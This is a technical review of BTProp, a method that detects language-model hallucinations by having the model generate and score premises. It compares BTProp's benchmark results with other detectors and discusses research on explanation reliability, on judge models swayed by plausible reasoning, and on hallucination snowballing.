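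Self-consistent errors are also harder to detect with the kind of score that BTProp uses. Tan and colleagues tested one such score, the probability of "True", on four models and two datasets. Its AUROC was 9 to 15 percentage points lower for self-consistent errors than for inconsistent ones. For Qwen2.5-14b on science questions, it was 53%, barely better than guessing.

The experiment repeated the same question instead of asking about related statements, so it doesn't directly show how often an error spreads to the premises. BTProp depends on cases where a model is consistently wrong about one statement but right about related ones.

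Different models often make different persistent errors. Llama3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Tan and colleagues' detector found these errors better when they trained it on the internal activity of a second model as well as the first. These results suggest a simple change to BTProp in which a different model scores the premises. That would also make the independence assumption more plausible, though not fully. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) points out that separate language models still share training text, similar designs and some of the same tendencies to hallucinate.

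### One emission table for every subject

All the factors depend on an emission table that Hou and colleagues estimated once, from biographies, with gpt-3.5-turbo. They also use it for science questions, a mixed set of topics, and a different model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. There is no strong reason to expect the numbers to be the same across topics or models. A model may be overconfident about the lives of obscure people but reliable on basic physics. The table would then give too little weight to its scores for premises about water, and so underrate contradicting premises like the ones in the Everest example.

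The sample is also small. If the 120 examples are single sentences and half of them are true, the values for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 come from about five true statements and eight false ones. A few different answers could reverse the effect of every premise in that range.

Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, tested how well such corrections carry over. They fitted functions that convert a model's raw confidence into a more accurate probability, much as the emission table does. The functions worked well on the kind of data used to fit them, but unevenly on other datasets and models. A function could transfer well from one dataset to another but badly in the opposite direction. All the questions were mathematical, so carrying a correction from biographies to physics may well be harder.

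The obvious solution is to fit a new table for each subject and model. This requires labelled statements, which can be expensive to collect, as *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (2026) notes. However, few may be needed. Ma and colleagues often got good results from as few as 50 examples with isotonic regression, which never gives a higher score a lower probability. Isotonic regression would merge the emission table's ranges from 0.4 to 0.7 and from 0.7 to 0.9, because the probability falls from 0.40 to 0.38 between them. A confident contradicting premise would have the same effect as before, and one scored 0.8 would still slightly favour the statement it was meant to refute. Only new data could show whether that oddity is real.

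## Do self-generated premises make hallucination detection more accurate?

BTProp as a whole detects false statements somewhat better than asking the model directly whether a statement is true or false, but the premises may not be the reason. In the only experiment that used premises alone, detection was worse than with the direct question. Hou and colleagues ran their tests on two models that are now old, gpt-3.5-turbo-0125 and Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

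### How BTProp compares with other methods

The tests used three datasets of text written by language models. Wikibio-GPT3 consists mainly of biographies, while FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT cover subjects such as physics, chemistry and computer science. The detector judges single sentences in Wikibio-GPT3 and FactCheckGPT, and short segments in FELM-Science. Hou and colleagues limited each tree to two levels below the target statement. They removed by hand some sentences that make no checkable claim, such as "Sure!", which the original labels count as true. Their figures are therefore not comparable with other papers' results on the same datasets.

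The emission table is based on 120 examples, half of Wikibio-GPT3. Each example is a whole biography, so the table probably draws on several hundred sentences. This makes its odd value for scores between 0.7 and 0.9 less likely to be a chance result of a very small sample.

BTProp's main competitor is SelfCheckGPT, which also needs no outside source. It has the model write more responses to the original request (20 here) and checks whether each one agrees with the sentence being tested. For example, someone's birthplace should stay the same across responses if the model has learned it, but will probably vary if the model is guessing. The table gives AUROC followed by AUC-PR, both in per cent.

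| Dataset | Model | Direct question | SelfCheckGPT | BTProp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikibio-GPT3 | gpt-3.5-turbo | 73.1 / 85.7 | 82.6 / 91.3 | 80.7 / 90.4 |
| Wikibio-GPT3 | Llama-3-8B | 71.0 / 85.7 | 77.0 / 86.8 | 74.0 / 86.2 |
| FELM-Science | gpt-3.5-turbo | 75.5 / 37.2 | 77.4 / 45.7 | 79.1 / 52.3 |
| FELM-Science | Llama-3-8B | 76.1 / 38.2 | 77.8 / 39.5 | 77.8 / 48.2 |
| FactCheckGPT | gpt-3.5-turbo | 76.0 / 52.6 | 74.9 / 49.7 | 79.4 / 54.3 |
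| FactCheckGPT | Llama-3-8B | 71.9 / 47.6 | 72.5 / 46.4 | 73.9 / 49.1 |

BTProp beat the direct question in all six comparisons, by 1.7 to 7.6 points of AUROC. SelfCheckGPT beat BTProp on the biographies with both models, probably because biographies are full of isolated facts that vary between responses when a model is guessing and get little support from other facts.

AUC-PR scores differ greatly between datasets because the share of false statements differs. Most of the biography sentences are false, so even a weak detector scores around 80% on them. On FELM-Science, a method that barely beat guessing scored 17.2%, which suggests that only about one segment in six is false. BTProp scored 52.3% there, about three times as high, and its 15.1-point lead over asking the model directly is the most impressive result in the table.

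In Hou and colleagues' results on FELM-Science and FactCheckGPT, BTProp leads the strongest competitor on each measure by 0 to 3.4 points of AUROC and 1.5 to 6.6 points of AUC-PR. The 0 is a tie with SelfCheckGPT on FELM-Science with Llama. Hou and colleagues report an improvement of 3% to 9% over the best competing methods, but the differences in points don't quite match that range, and converting them to relative percentages doesn't produce it either.

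The comparison also included Maieutic Prompting and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model reasons in writing before it gives a verdict. Chain-of-thought prompting did badly on FELM-Science, with an AUROC of 56.3% for gpt-3.5-turbo. The model called most statements true after reasoning about them. So having the model produce reasons doesn't by itself improve its judgment, at least with these models.

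### Premises on their own

Hou and colleagues tested which part of BTProp matters by running it on FELM-Science with gpt-3.5-turbo and allowing only one way of generating statements at a time (an ablation).

| Statements in the tree | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| None (direct question) | 75.5 | 37.2 |
| Parts of the statement only | 67.9 | 31.2 |
| Premises only | 70.2 | 30.7 |
| Corrected versions only | 77.4 | 47.5 |
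| All three | 79.1 | 52.3 |

Premises alone lowered AUROC by 5.3 points and AUC-PR by 6.5 points compared with simply asking "True or False?". Corrected versions alone raised both. Hou and colleagues conclude that corrected versions contribute most and that the full combination works best, but when discussing the ablation they don't mention that two of the three strategies did worse than using no tree.

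Premises may still help, since the full method beat corrected versions alone by 1.7 points of AUROC and 4.8 points of AUC-PR. But splitting statements into parts may account for the whole gain, because a single fact is easier to correct than a sentence containing several. In the paper's example of the historian Adiele Afigbo, BTProp first separates his dates from his nationality and job, then generates alternative dates. The paper doesn't report a run of BTProp with splitting and corrected versions but without premises, which would be needed to isolate what premises contribute.

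The ablation also covers only one dataset and one model, and has no confidence intervals. If FELM-Science contained 100 false segments and 500 true ones, an AUROC near 75% would have a standard error of about three points. Differences between methods tested on the same segments can usually be estimated more precisely, so the 5.3-point drop may well be real, but the 1.7-point gain from combining the strategies is more doubtful.

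### Why premises alone may have done badly

The weak result has several possible explanations, but no experiment has tested any of them. The first, which is unrelated to premises, is that BTProp sorts every confidence score into one of five ranges before using it, whereas direct questioning uses the exact score. Two statements scored 0.91 and 0.99 are therefore tied in BTProp until other statements separate them.

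The emission table lets us estimate how much accuracy BTProp loses by using score ranges instead of exact scores. Ranking the biography sentences behind the table by range alone, with each tie counted as half, gives an AUROC of about 68%. The exact scores had an AUROC of 73.1% on that dataset, although the two figures may come from different halves of it. BTProp could thus lose about five points before the model writes any premises, roughly the size of the drop in the ablation. The loss would also help explain why splitting statements did badly. If it is similar on FELM-Science, premises may have had no effect, or even slightly improved on a lower starting point. The fair comparison is with a BTProp tree that contains only the target statement, and Hou and colleagues don't report one.

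The comparison with corrected versions is also uneven. Hou and colleagues tuned the emission values for corrected versions on their validation data because this improved performance. The tuned values give a contradicting corrected version much more weight than a confident contradicting premise (a factor of 0.4 compared with 0.66).

This makes a large difference in the Afigbo example. The model scored his false dates at 0.97, and BTProp generated three alternatives. If the NLI model labels all three as contradictions, they lower the estimated probability of the original dates from 0.67 to 0.12. Hou and colleagues also had the model score the alternatives in the ordinary way and got 0.97, 0.91 and 0.88. They point out that these scores still conflict with the original dates. But if BTProp treated the alternatives like premises, the probability would fall only to 0.52, because a score of 0.88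 counts slightly against the alternative itself. Part of the advantage of corrected versions may therefore come from the weight they receive.

Another possibility is that the ablation used premises for statements they don't suit. In the full method, the model can choose corrected versions instead for a statement about a number or a date. When premises are the only option, it has to find reasons for such statements too, and those reasons may be vague or just repeat the claim.

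The number of premises could also distort the ranking. Suppose a true statement and a false one both have scores above 0.9, and the model gives one confident premise that entails the true statement and four that entail the false one. BTProp then estimates their probabilities at 0.75 and 0.91, so the false statement ranks higher only because the model wrote more premises for it. Averaging the premises' effects would avoid this, but would also ignore real differences in the amount of evidence.

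The remaining explanations are problems already described. The entailment filter may discard good reasons and keep paraphrases, the model may repeat its original mistake in the premises, and an emission table based on biographies may work poorly for science. Some repairs are easy, such as using finer score ranges in the calculation, but finer ranges wouldn't help if the premises merely repeat the model's verdict.

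BTProp's gains may come more from generating corrected versions of a statement than from generating premises. With both gpt-3.5-turbo and Llama, its largest AUROC gain over the direct question was on biographies, where its rules favour corrected versions, although the gain with Llama was only 3.0 points. This explanation is a guess, because Hou and colleagues don't report how often the model chose each strategy.

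### When true premises make the estimate worse

The statement about the limited adoption of Linux shows that even true premises can make the model's judgment worse. The model had scored this true statement at only 0.37 before the premises about servers and Android lowered the score further. The premises therefore made a mild error worse rather than reversing a confident, correct answer.

The tree also contains a third premise, below the one about Android, that Android is built on the Linux kernel. Like the other two, it has a score of 0.99. Under BTProp's rules, the statement about Linux starts with an estimated probability of 0.33. If the premise about Android entails the one about its kernel, the three premises together lower the estimate to about 0.15. This true statement therefore gets a lower estimate than a statement with no premises and a direct score of zero, which gets 0.29.

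More premises of the same kind would not help, because they would also be about servers and phones. The statement has to specify what "adoption" means before anyone can test it. BTProp has the model replace pronouns in a target statement but has no step for resolving this sort of vagueness. The model could rewrite a vague statement in each of its possible senses and check each version separately, but someone would still have to decide which sense the author intended.

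### Biographies the model wrote itself

In the main tests, the models checked text that another model had written. Hou and colleagues also had Llama-3-8B-Instruct write biographies and then check its own claims, which is closer to what a user faces when deciding whether to trust an answer. FActScore, an automatic fact-checking tool, labeled the claims.

| Method | AUROC | AUC-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 67.7 | 63.2 |
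| Perplexity | 66.0 | 63.4 |
| Maximum sequence probability | 70.5 | 73.3 |
| Claim-conditioned probability | 75.8 | 78.1 |
| BTProp | 76.5 | 75.5 |

Two of the competing methods, perplexity and maximum sequence probability, measure only the probability the model assigned to its own wording. Claim-conditioned probability is more refined because, of the other words the model might have generated, it counts only those that would have changed the claim's meaning.

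BTProp did much better than asking the model directly. Compared with the best competing method, it scored 0.7 points higher on AUROC but 2.6 points lower on AUC-PR. This comparison did not include SelfCheckGPT, which had beaten BTProp on the other biographies. The result suggests that BTProp can find errors in text from the same model, which is encouraging because the model might have repeated those errors in its related statements. We can't tell from this result whether the premises contributed.

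### What the extra accuracy costs

Hou and colleagues name long running time as BTProp's main limitation. They report only relative running times, but a rough query count follows from their procedure. Suppose a statement does not split, and the model always answers "true" and gives three premises. For the target statement, BTProp needs one query to attempt a split, one for the confidence score, one to choose a strategy and one for the premises. Each of the three premises needs a score, a choice of strategy and a prompt for further premises, and each of the nine premises at the next level needs a score. That makes 22 queries instead of one, plus the runs of the NLI model. Every "false" verdict adds another premise prompt. A third level of premises would raise the total to 67.

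SelfCheckGPT also needs many queries. To check a single sentence, it generates 20 further responses and compares each one with the sentence in a separate query, for a total of 40 queries. However, it can reuse the responses for every sentence in a text, so a biography of eight sentences needs 180 queries, or 22.5 per sentence. It can also run many of these queries at the same time, while BTProp must finish one level of the tree before starting the next. In the paper's plots of performance against time, SelfCheckGPT's results level off as the number of responses grows, while BTProp takes longer but reaches a higher AUC-PR. The extra time may be worthwhile for a few important statements.

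Hou and colleagues suggest expanding only some branches of the tree to save time. The ablation suggests that dropping the premises and keeping the corrected versions would be a simpler way to do so. On FELM-Science, corrected versions alone came within 1.7 points of the full method's AUROC, and BTProp does not score them separately or generate anything below them in the tree.

### Evidence from later models

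There appears to be no independent replication of BTProp, and no study that isolates the effect of self-generated premises on a model from 2025 or 2026. *OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), the broadest recent comparison of detectors, tests 16 methods under the same conditions on 17 datasets. None of them generates premises, but they include BTProp's two main baselines, the True/False question and SelfCheckGPT, so the results show how stable those baselines are.

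Whether SelfCheckGPT outperforms the direct question depends on the model. On question answering with Llama-3.1-8B, a version of SelfCheckGPT that uses an NLI model had an AUROC of 73.7%, compared with 71.6% for the direct question. With Qwen3-8B, a newer model of the same size, SelfCheckGPT fell to 62.6% and the direct question reached 76.9%. The larger Qwen3-14B showed a similar gap. The order can also change with the task. When Qwen3-8B had to answer from retrieved documents, SelfCheckGPT was well ahead (67.9% to 56.7%).

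Li and colleagues used five further responses, while Hou and colleagues used 20, and they used a different version of SelfCheckGPT. These differences may have put SelfCheckGPT at a disadvantage. Li and colleagues also took their labels from another language model, GPT-4o-mini. Even so, BTProp's lead of a few points with gpt-3.5-turbo is poor evidence that it would beat either method on a different model. The direct question does not reliably work well on newer models either, since its AUROC was 60% in the tests by Matta and colleagues.

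Comparing BTProp's published scores with those of newer methods on other datasets can't fill the gap. Belikova and Rykov (2026), in *Mycelium*, argue that a detector's score depends on both the detector and the benchmark. In one of their illustrations, the same prediction about which part of a text is false scores from 0.27 to 1.00, depending on whether the benchmark marks errors by character, word, named entity or sentence. The same problem arises within the BTProp paper, where asking Llama directly had an AUROC of 71.0% on Wikibio-GPT3 and 67.7% on biographies Llama wrote itself. Llama judged sentences in one test and separate claims in the other, and the authorship and labels also differed, so the lower score doesn't show that Llama is worse at judging its own work.

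A related method suggests that generated text can be useful evidence. *Enhancing Hallucination Detection via Future Context* (2025) has a model continue a text past the sentence under test, then checks the new sentences for hallucinations. False sentences were more often followed by further false ones, and a false continuation was especially helpful for detecting that the original sentence was false. Premises might help in the same way if a model that treats a false statement as true tends to generate false reasons for it and then gives those reasons low scores, which would make BTProp lower its estimate for the statement. However, a continuation is not an argument for the sentence before it, so the finding may not carry over to premises.

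## Are the premises true, and do they bear on the statement?

Premises may have performed poorly on their own because language models write bad ones, or because BTProp uses good ones poorly. A premise can fail in four ways, and BTProp has some defence against each.

### False, irrelevant, inconclusive or misused

The simplest failure is a false premise. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) asked InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, how long a manga artist's best-known series was. According to the accompanying text, that series had 24 volumes and a different one had 64. The model wrote that the artist's series "has 64 chapters".

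A premise can also be true but irrelevant. Tu, Ni and Bi (2026), in *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, created extreme cases by inserting facts such as the length of the Earth's orbit into reasoning about unrelated trivia questions. Irrelevance is usually harder to spot, as when a medical study concerns the right drug but a different disease.

A relevant premise may still fail to establish its conclusion. In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to refute the true claim that only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT mentioned proposals for future missions and concluded that more than one spacecraft had been there. It also wrote that Neptune's 14 known moons contradict the claim that the planet has more than 13.

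Finally, the model can draw the wrong conclusion from sound premises. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, then answered "George Atzerodt".

BTProp uses the confidence score to catch false premises and the NLI model to catch irrelevant or inconclusive ones. It avoids the last failure by using a formula instead of the model to draw the conclusion. This could help with another of Si and colleagues' examples, the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. ChatGPT called it false, explaining that Hughes died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and is buried in a cemetery in the Bronx. An NLI model should recognise that this explanation entails the claim. If the explanation had a confidence score of at least 0.9, it would multiply the odds that the claim is true by 1.52, whatever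 verdict came before it.

### How often the reasons are true

Ye and Durrett tested whether models' explanations were true and whether they logically supported the models' answers. They gave models questions with text containing the answer, and had them answer and explain. One dataset contained artificial puzzles, such as "If Danielle is a student and Mary hangs out with Danielle, who hangs out with a student?" The other was a version of HotpotQA, a reading test, with misleading paragraphs added. An explanation counted as factual if it agreed with the text, and as consistent if it entailed the model's answer. The table gives percentages for explanations written after the answer, the order BTProp also uses.

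| Model and dataset | Answer correct | Explanation factual | Explanation consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, puzzles | 54.8 | 51.6 | 95.2 |
| InstructGPT, HotpotQA | 54.0 | 69.2 | 82.0 |
| text-davinci-002, puzzles | 81.6 | 83.2 | 96.4 |

The explanations usually matched the answers but were often false. When InstructGPT had to explain before answering the puzzles, its explanations were factual more often (72.8%) but matched its answers less often (64.8%).

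False explanations were still useful, because they mostly accompanied wrong answers. The published percentages for HotpotQA imply that InstructGPT gave a false explanation for 9 of its 135 correct answers and 68 of its 115 wrong ones. Finding a false explanation should therefore multiply the odds that the answer is correct by about 0.11, and finding a true one by only 2.3.

BTProp gives much less weight to a false reason. Even if a premise that entails a statement were certainly false, BTProp would only halve the odds that the statement is true, because it assumes that half of true statements have a false premise that entails them. InstructGPT rarely gave false reasons for correct answers, so BTProp may be underusing some of its best evidence. However, Ye and Durrett could check each explanation against the text, which is a much more reliable way to identify a false premise than a low confidence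 score.

In a more recent study, *When Retrieval Helps and Distracts* (Deka and Singh, 2026), Gemma, Qwen and Gemini models judged health claims as supported, contradicted or unaddressed, and wrote the evidence for each verdict. Two biotechnology students rated 100 outputs without knowing which system had produced them. They gave the evidence the same rating in 56 cases, and rated it as at least partly supported in only 11 of these.

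That figure is probably too pessimistic as a general estimate. The students agreed with the verdict in only 13 of 69 cases, but the systems averaged between 41% and 50% accuracy on the full test set, depending on the type of system. Either the 100 outputs were unusually bad or the students applied a stricter standard than the dataset's labels reflect. Some of the systems also had access to medical abstracts, so the ratings do not apply only to evidence written from memory. The best-performing models were mid-sized open ones, Gemma-4-31B and Qwen3.5-27B, which may write worse evidence than the strongest models available.

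It is also hard to judge whether a premise is good. The students' agreement on whether evidence was supported was only 0.39, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Two stronger models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8, differed markedly in how well they matched the students' shared judgments. Deka and Singh also used four NLI models to test whether trusted reference evidence entailed the generated evidence, and the share labelled as entailment ranged from 7.6% to 67.2% depending on the model. These were medical passages, whereas BTProp tests single sentences, but the range suggests that the choice of NLI model could greatly affect which premises it keeps.

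Good evidence improved the verdicts. Deka and Singh measured them by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to each of the three possible verdicts. When models only had to choose a verdict, reference evidence raised their average score from 33.1% to 64.8%, while abstracts retrieved from PubMed, a database of biomedical research, raised it only to 34.3%. For specialised medical classifiers, reference evidence raised the score from 54.7% to 69.2%, but the PubMed abstracts lowered it to 38.6%.

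Many of the abstracts were on the right subject but did not address the claim. The abstracts helped in judging claims drawn from research papers but hurt in judging many public health claims, which may need news reports or official guidance instead. This supports using BTProp's strict filter, which may discard some good reasons but should also discard material that is only on the same topic.

### Refuting and supporting

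A model that is better at supporting statements than refuting them would give BTProp weaker evidence against false statements than for true ones. Some evidence for such a gap comes from programming. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) collected 324 incorrect programs from online competitions. For each one, a model had to produce a valid input on which the program gives the wrong output. They could check each input automatically by running a correct program on it.

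OpenAI's o3-mini found a counterexample for fewer than 10% of the programs, even when it received a correct solution. Its competition rating implied that it could solve about 49% of the problems from scratch. DeepSeek-R1 did no better at finding counterexamples, and letting the models run code made little difference.

The comparison exaggerates the gap between solving and refuting, because the models were asked to solve ordinary problems but to refute programs with unusually well-hidden errors. Sinha and colleagues chose programs with subtle errors, preferring those that had passed all the original tests before a human expert found a fault, and removed any that random inputs could break. The models date from early 2025, so the percentages may be very different now.

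The results probably carry over poorly to factual claims. A program is supposed to work on every permitted input, so showing that it is incorrect may require searching through an enormous number of inputs. But refuting the claim that Sydney is the capital of Australia requires only the fact that Canberra is. A model that has learned this fact can use it both to refute the false claim and to support the true one.

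Some factual claims resemble the programming task. To refute "All mammals give birth to live young", a model has to think of an exception, such as the platypus. A claim that something exists is harder to refute than to support. One example proves that some birds can fly backwards, but disproving that claim would require ruling out every species. Whether refuting is harder than supporting therefore depends partly on the form of the statement. Refutations are also harder to check for facts than for programs, because a computer can run a counterexample to a program, while a factual counterexample is another claim that may be false.

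Models may also process truth and falsehood differently. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, studied the internal activity of 16 open models and found that the models encode truth and falsehood asymmetrically and have a separate signal for statements that are neither. This is a reason not to assume that supporting and contradicting premises are equally reliable, though it doesn't show that models are worse at giving reasons against a statement.

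A related skill is noticing a faulty premise that someone else has supplied. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take the Premise for Granted*, inserted errors into 1,200 mathematics problems. In one problem, 10% of a library's books are in German according to one sentence and 20% according to a later one. The 15 models pointed out between 4.0% and 40.5% of the errors without any warning, and between 53.5% and 77.9% when the prompt told them to check the premises. OpenAI's o4-mini improved the most, from 4.0% to 74.2%.

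The benchmark counted an error as noticed only if the model mentioned it in its answer, but some models noticed errors while reasoning and didn't mention them. The benchmark also didn't test the instruction to check on problems without errors. Some of the improvement could therefore come from models reporting errors more readily, which would also produce false alarms.

BTProp explicitly prompts the model to judge whether each premise is true, so it should benefit from any improvement such a prompt brings. But it would miss the error in the library problem, because it scores each premise separately. Either percentage could be correct on its own, and only comparing the two percentages reveals the error.

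### Whether premises change the model's estimate

A simpler alternative to BTProp's formula is to put the premises in the prompt and ask about the statement again. This works only if supporting premises raise the model's estimate of how likely the statement is to be true, contradicting premises lower it, and irrelevant ones leave it unchanged. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this holds for Llama 2 and OLMo models with 7 or 13 billion parameters.

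One of their questions is whether New York has its shortest period of daylight in December or June. The premises that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December falls in winter there support the answer "December" and contradict "June". A second dataset used short descriptions of pictures that the model could not see. Schouten and colleagues mainly measured the models' internal activity, but they also rescaled the probabilities of the words "correct" and "incorrect" to sum to one, much as BTProp does with "True" and "False". The table gives the average of this score for Llama2-7b.

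| Dataset | With supporting premises | No premises | With contradicting premises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.61 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| Picture descriptions | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

The averages moved in the right direction, but irrelevant text also had a large effect. Schouten and colleagues compared the change caused by an unrelated premise $q'$ with the change caused by the relevant premise $q$, where $p(h)$ is the score of the statement on its own:

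$$\text{error} = \frac{|p(h \mid q') - p(h)|}{|p(h \mid q) - p(h)|}$$

If irrelevant premises had no effect on a model's scores, its error would be 0. Llama2-7b's error was 0.90 on the science questions and 1.41 on the picture descriptions, so an unrelated premise typically changed the score about as much as a relevant one, or more. Replacing the premise with random characters gave similar errors (0.96 and 1.18). The averages look better than the individual scores because these changes can go in either direction and partly cancel out.

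The model also had trouble with premises labelled incorrect in the prompt. When a picture description that supported a statement was labelled incorrect, the average score was 0.58, almost the same as when it was labelled correct. The score seems to have depended mostly on the content of the description and very little on the label.

Classifiers that read the model's internal activity did better, especially when trained on examples with premises. One of the best for science questions gave supported statements an average score of 0.92 and contradicted ones 0.10, though unrelated premises had more than half the effect of relevant ones. When Schouten and colleagues altered Llama2-13b's internal representation of the premises to make them look less true, the probability of the statements those premises supported fell by up to about ten percentage points. So the model appears to use its assessment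 of a premise when judging a related statement, but not reliably.

These models are small and old, and newer ones may handle premises much better. BTProp avoids the problem anyway, because it never shows the model the premises and the target statement together when it asks for a confidence score.

### The effect of plausible reasons on a judge

Putting the premises in the prompt also risks persuading the model of something false. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this on 14 models that can process images. Each model saw a picture, a question and a proposed answer, and judged whether the answer was correct. The researchers then added an explanation supporting the answer and changed nothing else.

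Without an explanation, the judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers on average. They rejected 29.7% when given an ordinary explanation and 28.6% when given step-by-step reasoning. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect (29.9%), although Cai and colleagues tried 41 techniques, including threats. The judges also rejected fewer correct answers, 12.6% with ordinary explanations compared with 23.3% without. Because the two changes nearly cancelled out, overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points.

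Cai and colleagues used signal detection theory to find out whether explanations made judges worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or only more willing to accept answers. $R_w$ is the share of wrong answers that judges rejected, and $R_c$ is the share of correct answers they rejected. The function $z$ converts a share into a position on the normal curve, with $z(0.5) = 0$.

$$d' = z(R_w) - z(R_c), \qquad c = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(R_w) + z(R_c)\right]$$

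A higher $d'$ means that a judge distinguishes right from wrong answers better, and a lower $c$ means that it accepts answers more readily. The average rates give $d' = 0.54$ and $c = -0.46$ without explanations, and $d' = 0.61$ and $c = -0.84$ with ordinary explanations. Cai and colleagues calculated both for each judge separately and also found a clear fall in $c$ and no clear change in $d'$.

If explanations raised all scores about equally, the order of the statements, and therefore AUROC, would barely change, though a user with a fixed cut-off would miss more hallucinations. But a one-sided prompt produces supporting premises for statements the model judges true and contradicting premises for those it judges false. Showing those premises to a judge would probably push each score further towards the original verdict, even when that verdict was wrong.

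Generic explanations with no specific support made the judges slightly less willing to accept answers. Reasoning taken from a different question made them much less willing, raising the rejection of correct answers by 30.7 percentage points. Two judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers when they saw explanations, though explanations misled Luna on a second dataset. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but not for every model.

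Tu and colleagues ran a similar test with text alone, and the effect of seeing the reasoning depended strongly on the judge. Qwen3-8B answered only 23.2% of their 500 factual questions correctly. Their figures imply that Qwen3-8B as a judge accepted about 50% of the wrong answers on their own and 86% when it saw the reasoning behind them. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the share fell from 29% to 8%, but Claude also rejected more of the correct answers, 44% instead of 9%. When a stronger model, DeepSeek-V3.1, wrote the answers and reasoning, every judge accepted more answers after seeing the reasoning.

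For self-checking, it matters whether a model treats its own reasoning differently from another model's. Tu and colleagues found little difference when Qwen models judged an answer immediately after writing it.

Tu and colleagues found that adding true but irrelevant sentences to the reasoning made most judges reject more answers, as mismatched reasoning had with pictures. On a set where 44.8% of the answers were correct, DeepSeek-V3.1 accepted 24.4% of all the answers with the original reasoning, but only 1.0% with four irrelevant facts added at the beginning. GPT-4o's acceptance rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4%. The same facts had less effect at the end. A few irrelevant premises could therefore lead a judge to reject a true statement, although the added facts were more obviously out of place than most premises a model would write.

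People are also easy to mislead. Si and colleagues had 80 people check difficult claims, in groups of 16 that each got a different kind of help. One group saw ChatGPT's explanation of its verdict, while another saw one explanation from ChatGPT of why the claim was true and one of why it was false. ChatGPT based all these explanations on passages from Wikipedia.

| Help given | Accuracy when ChatGPT's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
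|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
| Explanation of its verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

Explanations for one side helped people when ChatGPT was right but misled them when it was wrong. When people saw explanations for both sides, ChatGPT's errors misled them less, but they found it harder to recognise when it was right, because it could also write a convincing case for the wrong answer. Overall, neither kind of explanation made people significantly more accurate than the Wikipedia passages alone.

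The figures in the table imply that one-sided explanations give higher accuracy when more than 60% of the model's verdicts are right, and two-sided explanations when fewer are. ChatGPT was right on 78% of these claims when it had the Wikipedia passages, but only 59.5% without them. The two kinds would therefore have been about equally useful with a model working from memory, as in self-checking, if people had responded to its explanations in the same way.

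## Does the verdict shape the reasons that follow it?

A one-sided prompt can be criticized as circular because it asks only for reasons that agree with the verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the misconception behind it can also shape the reasons and their scores. BTProp's calculation then moves the estimate further from the truth for the statements that most need checking.

The reply is that the model scores each premise afresh, without seeing its earlier verdict or the statement it was arguing about. Logic helps too. No true premise entails a false statement, and no true premise contradicts a true one. If the verdict is wrong, every premise that would really prove it must therefore be false, and a model that recognises falsehoods may give it a low score. (BTProp also keeps premises that merely follow from the statement, and these can be true even when the statement is false.)

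The table applies BTProp's numbers to a false statement. The statement's direct score is at least 0.9, which gives a starting estimate of 0.67. The table assumes two premises, each of which entails or contradicts the statement.

| Verdict in the premise prompts | Both premises scored 0.9 or more | Both premises scored under 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| "true", so the premises support the statement | 0.82 | 0.50 |
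| "false", so the premises contradict it | 0.47 | 0.81 |

If the model answers "true" to a false statement and gives its premises high scores, the objection is right and the error grows. The estimate can fall in two ways. The model may answer "true" but then give its own premises low scores. Or it may answer "false" in the premise prompts, even though it scored the statement highly when asked directly, and then give the premises for that answer high scores. BTProp corrected the claim about water freezing at −40°C on Everest in this second way. Neither correction takes the estimate far below 0.5. The second depends on two prompts happening to produce different answers, so the reply to the objection depends mainly on how often models give their own false premises low scores when scoring them alone.

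### Snowballing

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, measured this for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which were leading models at the time. They wrote three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions. The first set asked whether a number between 1,000 and 20,000 was prime. The second asked whether any US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college. Each question in the third listed 12 flights and asked whether a traveller could use them to get from one city to another.

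All these questions take several steps to work out, but GPT-4 began 95.67% of its responses with "Yes" or "No", and ChatGPT 98.40%. GPT-4 was right only 16.6% of the time and ChatGPT 39.87%. When the models gave a wrong answer, they always went on to justify it. GPT-4 said that 9677 is not prime because 13 × 745 = 9677, but the product is 9685. To support another wrong answer, it said that John P. Hale was a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania.

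Zhang and colleagues then asked about each false claim in a new session. When asked whether Hale had attended the University of Pennsylvania, GPT-4 said no and named Bowdoin College. It rejected 87.03% of its own false claims this way, and ChatGPT rejected 67.37% of its own. Zhang and colleagues call the pattern snowballing because an early mistake leads the model to make more mistakes it would otherwise avoid.

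This is the best evidence for the reply to the circularity objection, but the rates probably overstate how well the models recognise false claims. They count only false claims, so a model inclined to say "no" would do well even if it couldn't tell true claims from false ones. The claims were also easy to check. ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo) accepted about a third of its false claims here, but the same line of models gave scores of at least 0.7 to 45% of the false biography statements used for BTProp's emission table.

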